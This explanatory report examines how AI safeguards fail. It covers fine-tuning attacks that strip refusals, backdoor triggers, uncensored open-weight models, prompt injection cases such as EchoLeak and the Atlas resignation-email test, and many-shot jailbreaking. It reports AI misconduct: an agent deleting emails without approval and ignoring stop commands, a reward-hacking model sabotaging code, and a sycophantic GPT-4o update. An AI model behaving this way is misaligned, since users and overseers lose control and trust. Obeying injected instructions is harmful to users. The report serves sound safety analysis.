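Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on popular public datasets not designed to cause harm. The table shows the harmfulness rate before and after fine-tuning.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
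| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% to 23.9% | 0.6% to 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | Not tested | 0% to 18.8% |

These increases are much smaller, but they occurred when users only wanted to make the model more useful. The models also became consistently more likely to answer requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than other harmful requests, perhaps because the original safety training had covered those topics less thoroughly.

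Both models are now obsolete, and the tests measured the models' own replies, not what would get past the classifiers in today's products. Researchers have since mostly tried to explain the effect, and have not overturned the finding.

### Why so little training is enough

One explanation is that safety training can succeed by changing little more than the opening words of a reply, which *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) calls "shallow safety alignment". A model writes its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Once a reply has begun with an apology, even a model without safety training is likely to continue with a refusal.

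Researchers can measure how deep the change goes by comparing the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token w. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(w) log(p(w) / q(w)),

where p is the safety-trained model's probability, q is the original model's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose only two openings are possible, and the trained model refuses with probability 95% while the original refuses with probability 5%. With natural logarithms, D is about 2.65. If the two models agree about the twentieth token, D is zero there. In real models the 2024 study found that the difference was concentrated at the start of the reply. It also found that making an untrained model begin with a refusal was enough to make it about as safe as a trained one.

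If safety depends on the first few tokens of a response, fine-tuning only has to change those tokens to remove it. That would explain why ten examples can undo the effect of a large safety dataset, and why examples of harmless obedience can do as much damage as harmful ones.

Newer work complicates this account. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of harmfulness in a model's activations become clearer as a harmful reply gets longer, at least when researchers read them at the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. The internal signal of harm is therefore not shallow, even if its effect on the text is. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, and proposes making the model write an assessment of the request and a decision before it answers, which spreads the effect of training across the whole assessment. The design is meant for attacks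 in conversation, so its resistance to fine-tuning is a separate question.

The other main explanation concerns the model's activations, the thousands of numbers it computes at each step. A direction is a fixed pattern r across these numbers, and its strength in activations h is h·r = Σ hᵢrᵢ. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models and found that suppressing a single direction in each largely stopped refusals, while strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests.

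If refusals on every topic depend on the same signal, a small change that weakens the signal will weaken all of them. This fits Qi's finding that training on ten examples affected a model's responses to hundreds of unrelated requests.

The view that a single direction inside the model controls refusal now seems too simple. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports several independent directions that influence refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model's recognition of harm is distinct from its tendency to refuse, and that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely affects that recognition. Together with the any-depth result, this suggests that fine-tuning mostly breaks the link between recognising harm and refusing. The two explanations are compatible,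 since one concerns where in the reply safety training acts and the other concerns what inside the model produces the effect.

Neither says much about why lessons in mathematics should disturb refusals. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers an answer based on curvature. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small distance η against the gradient g, the direction in which the training error rises fastest. Suppose that g initially has no component in the directions on which safety depends. The first step does no damage. But the gradient changes as the parameters move, and after one step it is approximately

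g − ηHg,

where H is a matrix describing the curvature of the error. Hg can have a component in the safety-sensitive directions even though g has none. If H stays roughly constant, the total movement after k steps is about

−kηg + ½k(k − 1)η²Hg.

The second term starts very small but grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so training that is harmless at first can later damage the model's safety behaviour.

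This shows how harmless training could weaken safety, but not how often it will. It also assumes that safety depends on an identifiable set of directions in the parameters. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) disputes that assumption, having found no set of directions that governed safety without also governing useful behaviour. If this finding is right, a developer cannot protect safety simply by freezing part of the model.

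### Open-weight models altered by their users

A person who has downloaded a model can train it on anything, and no company can see or stop the training. The UK AI Security Institute states in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people with access to the weights can often easily reverse refusal training. They can also share the modified model.

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, analysed 8,608 public repositories of open-weight models whose safety behaviour someone had modified. In tests of 20 representative examples, the modified models complied with 80% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified ones. With so many repositories available, someone who wants a modified model rarely has to make it. The number of repositories is a poor guide to the number of dangerous users, however, because several may hold versions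 of the same model, and many people probably download them out of frustration with refusals on harmless subjects.

With some recent open models, an attacker may not need to alter the weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks it received. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of its successor, GLM-5.3, in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

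Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so their comparison deserves some caution. AISI, which has no such interest, similarly found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and that a few repeated attempts overcame the occasional refusal. These results should not count as removal by fine-tuning, because where a developer did little refusal training, there was little to remove.

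### Fine-tuning services run by developers

Some developers fine-tune closed models on data that customers upload, then let the customers use the results through the developers' servers. Qi and colleagues weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety behaviour this way in 2023, and OpenAI's checks on uploaded data did not stop them. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reported that fine-tuning could still make models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic comply with very dangerous requests.

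The developer still has options here that it loses when it releases the weights. It can inspect the training data, test the finished model, run classifiers on every message, and close the account. An altered model behind a good output classifier is much less useful to an attacker than the same model on the attacker's own computer. The 2025 result is therefore strong evidence that further training removed the model's refusals, but weaker evidence about what a customer could get from a service that applied all of these checks.

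### Accidental loss when a business adapts a model

A business with nothing to hide may still have no reason to check whether fine-tuning has weakened a model's safety behaviour. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model as a chatbot for high school students. If the company tests only whether the chatbot has become better at schoolwork, it won't notice that the chatbot has also become more willing to discuss dangerous subjects.

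Businesses rarely adapt a model just once. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes organisations that keep training a model as their tasks and requirements change, risking further loss of safety behaviour each time. Because even harmless data can cause this loss, the paper attributes it to fine-tuning itself and proposes choosing training examples by the parameter changes they would produce. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) also tries to measure how much each example degrades safety.

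The evidence for accidental loss of safety behaviour comes from laboratory experiments. They show convincingly that further training on ordinary data can cause it, but not how many companies' models have been affected. Public incident reports are unlikely to provide that number, because an outsider who gets a harmful reply from a company's chatbot usually can't tell whether the original model would have refused. The company could check quite easily by sending the same harmful requests to both versions of the model.

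### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can do more than remove refusals. In the original study of "emergent misalignment", Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples. In each one, a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming.

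On a selected set of questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The misaligned answers included a statement that AI should enslave humans and malicious advice to someone who only wanted suggestions. The selected questions were good at revealing the problem, and on a broader set the model's rate was about 6%.

In a control experiment in *Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code to use in a security class. The model trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, so bad code alone could not explain the change. In the original examples, the assistant was quietly harming the person it was supposed to help, and the model seems to have generalised from that conduct.

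The insecure-code model also behaved differently from a model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. It often still refused such requests, but gave harmful answers that nobody had asked for. In Anthropic's related reward-hacking experiment, which used a different kind of training, a model that learned to cheat at programming went on to sabotage research code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI offered a partial explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They found patterns in the model's activations that corresponded to kinds of character, including a toxic one. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened the toxic pattern. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of writer, and acting more like a malicious one may be an easier way to fit the fine-tuning data than learning to be careless only about code. The researchers reversed the change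 by training the model on a few hundred harmless examples.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models, both among the largest, showed it consistently when the researchers repeated the training with different random starting conditions. The models learned the coding task before they became misaligned, so in many cases stopping the training early avoided the problem. In one example, a model was misaligned on unrelated questions after 40 training steps, while stopping at step 8 preserved both its coding performance and its good behaviour. In other cases, the developer had to stop with 75% to 87% of the task learned to avoid misalignment.

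That makes emergent misalignment look more avoidable than it did in 2025, though a business would have to know to look for it. The apparent link with size is a little worrying because commercial models are larger than most of those tested, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Screening the training data

A fine-tuning service can screen data for harmful examples before training on it. Qi and colleagues tested this defence on the 100 harmful examples from their experiment. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers, and two other tools did no better overall. GPT-4 flagged all 100 examples, so a more capable screener would have stopped that attack. But none of the four tools flagged any of the ten obedience examples, which contained nothing harmful.

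Recent work suggests that better screening of training data has not solved this problem. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. A month later, Clarke and colleagues reported in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a hidden backdoor in small models once someone adds clean, contrasting data. A screener that judges examples one at a time is poorly suited to detecting harm that depends on the whole dataset.

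Developers can also mix safety examples into the customer's data. This is useful for an honest business, but it restores only part of the safety behaviour that fine-tuning removes. In Qi's tests, adding 100 safety examples to the 100 harmful ones cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23%. Adding 1,000 to the harmless Alpaca data cut the rate from 31.8% to 22.1%, still four times the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

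Testing the model after further training catches some of the cases that earlier checks miss, but a determined customer can defeat this test too. Qi and colleagues trained a model that answered only 4.2% of harmful requests in an ordinary test, but 63.3% when the requests included a secret trigger. Classifiers that run while the customer is using the model have an advantage over testing beforehand because they check the requests the customer actually sends.

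### Tamper-resistant training and filtered data

None of this helps once the weights are public, so researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive in the hands of an attacker. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed rehearsing the attack during training. The developer repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, measures how unsafe the copy becomes, and adjusts the original so that the next attack achieves less. In simplified form, the developer looks for parameters θ that minimise

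E[S(A(θ))] + λR(θ).

Here A(θ) is the model after a simulated attack A, S measures how unsafe the attacked model is, E averages over many attacks, R measures lost usefulness, and λ is the weight given to R. The researchers reported that their safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

However, the average covers only the attacks the developer thought to simulate. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the attack could defeat safeguards that had seemed durable. Static tests of classifiers have the same weakness, but the developer of an open model cannot repair the copies people already have.

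Filtering pretraining data can keep a model from learning a dangerous subject such as virology. An attacker then has to teach the model that subject, which takes more than ten examples. Refusal tuning leaves the knowledge in the model, so the attacker only has to make it accessible again.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times better than safeguards added after pretraining, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard in an open-weight model can survive serious tampering.

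Filtering has limits. The filtered models were small, and a larger one might piece together more from the data that remains. They could also still use dangerous facts placed in the prompt by a user or a search tool. The approach suits some subjects better than others. A general assistant can do without detailed knowledge of pathogens, but a model that knows nothing about software flaws would be bad at writing secure software, which is one of the main things customers want from it.

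### How long does keeping the weights closed help?

In cybersecurity, the strongest safeguards exist only on closed models. They protect the public from a given capability only until an open model has it too. Estimates of how long that takes depend on what is compared and when.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, matched each major open model with the first public closed model to reach the same score on a general index. Epoch AI collects its own estimates in *Open-weight models*, and AISI has made separate ones for cybersecurity.

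| Source and date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Amazon Ergo (US) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |

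The 93-day figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro slightly overstates how long a closed safeguard gives protection. It counts from the release of Claude Fable 5.1, whose score Kimi matched, to December 3. But the protection for that level of general ability ended on November 4, when Kimi's weights became public, only 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out. The figure has grown since then because no better open model has appeared.

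There are also reasons to think the delay is longer. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be closer to the difference a user would notice.

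The cybersecurity estimates matter most here and are reasonably consistent. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. More recently, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed about equally on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, so the gap was about five months.

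Five months is useful if defenders use the time. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable open models arrived. But users aren't protected from a flaw until they have installed the fix. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that, for six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 could create working exploits from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

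A delay of this length would help less against biological misuse. A software company can release a fix in days, but vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take much longer to prepare. Filtering is therefore more valuable for biology, where it also seems to work best.

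## Why do system prompts and product updates fail?

A system prompt is only text, so a reply that breaks its rules can still reach the user unless the developer builds a separate check. If a shop tells its chatbot not to discuss medicine, a medical answer becomes less likely but remains possible. By contrast, a chatbot with no connection to the customer database cannot look up a customer's address, whatever anyone types.

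Chat software labels which parts of a model's input came from the operator, the user or a tool, so Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, slightly overstates the problem by describing the input as one undifferentiated sequence of tokens. But the labels are also part of the input, and the model has to learn from training how much weight to give each one.

Models differ widely in which instructions they learn to favour. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave eight models conflicting system and user instructions about matters such as formatting and word choice. Some models favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others the position of an instruction made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, usually followed the user, but the researchers could tell from its activations which instruction it would follow. Altering those activations raised its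 compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53%. This part of the study covered only four conflicts, none of them about safety.

Even when a model follows a safety prompt, the prompt may mostly make it more cautious about everything. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) distinguishes a model's general readiness to refuse from its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The standard measure of the second is

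d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, F is the share of harmless requests it refuses, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A model that refuses 80% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones has a d′ of about 2.5. If a sterner prompt raises the first figure to 90% and d′ stays the same, the second rises to about 11%. With Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1, though, refusals of benign requests barely rose.

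### Bad changes to Grok's instructions

An operator can fix or break a product in minutes by editing its system prompt. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on the social network X when users mention it, so many people see its mistakes.

In February 2025, users discovered that a prompt change had briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI reversed the change and blamed an employee who had recently come from OpenAI. In a post quoted by Willison, xAI's Igor Babuschkin wrote that the employee had not asked anyone at the company for confirmation.

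A more serious failure followed on May 14, when Grok spent several hours answering unrelated questions with remarks about the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* quotes xAI's explanation that someone had changed the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not say who had made the change.

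xAI said the change had bypassed its review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company reversed the change and promised to add checks on employees' edits, set up a 24-hour monitoring team, and publish Grok's system prompts.

Less than two months later, on July 8, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and endorsed antisemitic conspiracy theories. In the account quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced the behaviour to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before, which had accidentally added old instructions. After experimenting with the instructions, the company blamed three lines that told Grok to speak bluntly even if it caused offence, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply engagingly,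 like a human. Reflecting the tone led Grok to add more hate speech to threads that already contained it.

None of those lines mentions Hitler or Jews, and a reviewer could easily have approved each of them. Their effect depended on what users had posted, so xAI would have had to test the bot on hostile threads to see the danger.

The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled Grok. Staff had noticed the bad replies that morning, so the bot stayed online for roughly three hours or more afterward. xAI then removed the old instructions, restructured the system and added tests before release.

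Publishing the prompts had not helped, because the line about offending people was missing from the published history, as Willison pointed out. The public could see a different instruction, which xAI had given Grok over the July 4 weekend, not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed this line on July 8. In its explanation, xAI blamed only the old instructions, and outsiders cannot tell how much the newer line contributed.

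Accounts also differ on whether the model itself was at fault. In an August letter to members of Congress, obtained by Jewish Insider, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" and wrote that it had involved no change to the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning. But on July 12, Musk had written that he spent several hours trying to correct Grok through the system prompt, and had complained of "too much garbage" in the underlying model, as Maginative reports.

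Both explanations can be right. The added instructions could only bring out behaviour the model was already capable of, and its safety training did not prevent that behaviour. Since the same model had behaved better without them, the change in instructions was the main cause under this classification, though weak safety training probably contributed.

xAI patched the prompt again within a week. When asked for its surname, the newly released Grok 4 searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. One of the new lines told the model to base its responses on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of earlier versions of Grok (quoted in Willison, 2025).

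### Instructions planted by an attacker

Attackers plant text to mislead models, though nobody seems to have written the meme to mislead Grok 4. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content that a model will process, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise unread emails. One email contains instructions to forward the user's tax documents to a stranger, and the agent may follow them.

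The EchoLeak vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot showed that such an attack could work against a widely sold product. Copilot answers questions using a company's own emails and files. Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that a single crafted email could make Copilot leak internal data to an outsider without the user clicking anything. The attack got past several defences, including Microsoft's classifier for detecting prompt injection.

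The safeguards failed in a released product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Microsoft's advisory rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports that Microsoft had already fixed it and that there was no evidence of malicious use.

Developers try to prevent these attacks by training models to rank instructions by source. In the usual ranking, described in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), the system prompt comes first, the user second and tool outputs last. Training rewards the model for following the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. *IH-Challenge* (2026) provides a dataset for this purpose, including text disguised as a high-priority system instruction.

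A model's ranking of instructions resembles the permissions on a computer but is less reliable. An operating system runs code that checks whether a user may open a file, whereas a model has only a learned tendency to prefer some instructions to others. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that models can still give too much weight to a user's request when it conflicts with the system prompt. Models also learn fewer than five levels of priority, so an email from the user's manager and one from a stranger may both count as tool output.

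The training has nevertheless become quite effective. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks on the ranking and 97.13% of indirect attacks, which arrive through outside content (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). A 2.87% failure rate is still a problem for an agent that handles email all day. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 tries. The rate comes from OpenAI's own test attacks, and real attackers could do better or worse.

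Indirect attacks may be harder to resist because outside content often contains instructions that the agent should follow. For example, a programmer who asks an agent to install software expects it to follow the installation guide. An agent that ignored every instruction in a document would be safer but much less useful.

In its December 2025 post about Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software security organisation OWASP, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem", as reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026).

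In the meantime, OpenAI tries to find new attacks before others do. It trained a model to attack the Atlas agent in simulation, learn from the agent's reasoning and try again. In one test, the attacking model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks it had found and released the new version to all Atlas users.

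The company also advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it does not need and to review its requests for confirmation carefully. Limiting access is more dependable, because even a compromised agent cannot use an account it has no access to. A confirmation step gives similar protection only if the software enforces it. If the model controls when confirmation is required, an attack may cause it to skip the step.

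### Instructions lost when a conversation is shortened

An agent can also break a rule because the text it is working from no longer includes the rule. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and this limit is called its context window. When a long task is about to exceed the limit, the agent's software usually asks a model to summarise the work so far, then continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. If the summary leaves out a rule, the agent carries on without it.

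Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described such a case in February 2026. Yue had asked an OpenClaw agent running on a home computer to suggest emails to archive or delete, but to take no action without permission. Goldman (2026) reports in *Fortune* that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue's real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, which lost the instruction, according to a post by Yue that Willison quotes. The agent then began deleting emails.

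Yue sent several messages over the next few minutes telling the agent to stop, but it continued, so Yue ran to the computer to stop it. Compaction doesn't explain why those messages had no effect, since Yue sent them after the deletions had started.

The explanation for the first part also relies on Yue's own diagnosis. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had removed instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files but could not rule out having missed one. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* accordingly attributes the account to Yue.

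An experiment based on this incident makes the diagnosis more plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an open-weight OpenAI model an inbox and a similar instruction to wait for approval. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, a message told it to continue, and in 30 sessions it deleted at least one email without approval.

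The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing (about 37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it remained (8%). When the researchers repeated the rule just after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the rule therefore explains many of the deletions, but the agent sometimes disobeyed the rule even when it still had it.

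In broader tests, the compaction methods that Wang and colleagues studied kept an average of only 17% of such rules. In one set of conversations, about 90% of rules survived at 10,000 tokens but far fewer did at 100,000, which fits Yue's experience with the small and large inboxes. But most of the summarising models were fairly small, and the team built many of the long conversations by joining unrelated ones, which may have made an early rule look irrelevant.

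*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in more capable models on realistic work. The agents had to rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access and no implementation derived from the original. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

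For the models with the largest context windows, more frequent compaction barely affected how well they did the task. They could recover lost task details by rereading their own files, but not lost rules, which existed only in the conversation. A company that measured only task performance would therefore have missed the problem. In records of real users working with coding agents, summaries were about six times more likely to drop instructions about how to work or what not to do than descriptions of what to build.

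A missing rule is a different problem from the one OpenAI described in 2025, in which safeguards weaken over long conversations even though the rule may still be present. *Governance Decay* (2026) separates the two by giving an agent the same temptation with the rule present, compacted, absent or pinned in place. The two problems need different fixes, because training a model to obey its instructions more reliably cannot restore a rule that the software has deleted.

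Keeping rules out of the summary works much better. Wang and colleagues built a tool that collects the user's rules separately and adds them back after compaction. It preserved more than 90% of them, and agents then followed the rules in 93.4% to 96.3% of tests. Salle's software restores the system prompt after each compaction, so a rule placed there would survive, but Yue had given the instruction in conversation, as most users would. It would be safer still if the software required the user's approval for actions as hard to undo as deleting email.

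### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

A developer can also weaken a safeguard by replacing the model behind a product. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

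OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the cause. OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals, which score replies for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how memory was used and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

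A simple version of the total reward is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂,

where r₁ is the score from the main signal, r₂ is the score from user feedback, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.4, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid reply wins by 0.74 to 0.50. If it has only 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.62. OpenAI has not published its real weights, but the example shows how training can start to favour flattery even though the main signal still penalises it.

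The updated model did well in most of OpenAI's checks. Its results on automated tests, including tests of behaviour, were generally good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests focused on harm caused by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

The user trial was particularly unlikely to catch the problem. If people tend to approve of replies that agree with them, a test of what people like will favour the same flattery that the new reward signal encouraged.

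No formal measure detected the problem, and the only warning came from expert testers who talked to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off and some were more concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the positive test results, and it released the update. It later called this "the wrong call", although the decision is easier to criticise in hindsight because the warning was vague.

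By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change was a useful temporary patch, but OpenAI did not rely on it to correct a tendency that came from training.

The episode is hard to place in this classification. If OpenAI continued training the existing model, the mechanism is further training. But OpenAI describes its usual process as starting from a pretrained base model. If it did that here, the company replaced one version of the product with a worse one, and no finished model lost its safeguards. In both cases, going back to the previous version fixed the problem.

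OpenAI then changed how it approves updates. It said it would block a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even when user trials looked good. It added tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to give more weight to its expert testers. It also said it would announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one because it expected users to see little difference.

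## How do gains in capability defeat safeguards that used to be enough?

OpenAI's GPT-4o update went wrong because training made the model behave worse. Safeguards can also stop being enough when a new model behaves no worse than the old one but can do more.

Gains in capability can make a safeguard inadequate through four separate effects, which people often lump together by saying that more capable models are harder to control. First, a stronger model understands more kinds of request, so its safeguards have more to cover and are easier to get past. Second, it gives attackers a better tool for getting past them. Third, it knows more, so the same leak can do more harm. Fourth, it is more likely to recognise a test, so good test results are a less reliable guide to its behaviour in use, and failures are harder to predict.

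### More kinds of input to cover

GPT-4 could read encoded requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't, so its safety training had to cover these requests, which had hardly mattered before.

Long prompts created a similar problem. Language models above a certain size can learn a pattern from examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. GPT-3 was the first model to demonstrate this ability, called in-context learning. In 2024, Anil and colleagues found that a prompt with very many examples of an assistant answering harmful questions could lead a model to answer them too, despite its safety training.

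*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), a study of defences, reproduced the relation behind this finding in a small model from Meta. If p is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful reply, its negative log-likelihood is L = −ln p, which is large when the reply is unlikely. With n examples in the prompt, L follows a power law, which in its simplest form is

L(n) = C n^(−α),

where C and α are constants fitted to the results. Suppose C is 8 and α is 0.5. With one example, L is 8 and the probability is about 0.03%. With 16 examples it is about 14%, and with 256 it is about 61%. These constants are invented, but they show why a test with short prompts could miss the problem. They also show how the relation helps a defender, who can use it to estimate what would happen at lengths nobody has tested.

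A model that accepts only a few pages of text can't take in the hundreds of examples this attack uses. Developers lengthened the context window because customers wanted to work with long documents, and this also made the attack possible. Developers have since put classifiers around their strongest models, and an input classifier should detect a prompt full of harmful answers fairly easily. Models still tend to continue a pattern in the prompt, because users rely on the same in-context learning for ordinary tasks, such as showing a model how to format a table.

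Capability gains also help attackers more directly, because models can now help find weaknesses in other models' safeguards. Developers use the same ability for defence, as OpenAI did when it trained a model to attack its Atlas agent, so it is unclear which side benefits more.

### Why the same leak does more harm

Suppose a jailbreak works on 2% of harmful requests for both an old model and its successor. If the old model could only repeat textbook advice but the new one can find unknown flaws in widely used software, a successful jailbreak of the new model is much worse.

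After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale to try to measure this difference. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (no severity) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on four scores.

| Axis | What it measures | How scoring works |
|---|---|---|
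| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 4 for expert-level output with severe consequences; 0 ends the scoring at CJS-0 |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | 0 if it works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Higher if the model does more of the work |
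| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Full score if it is public; 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

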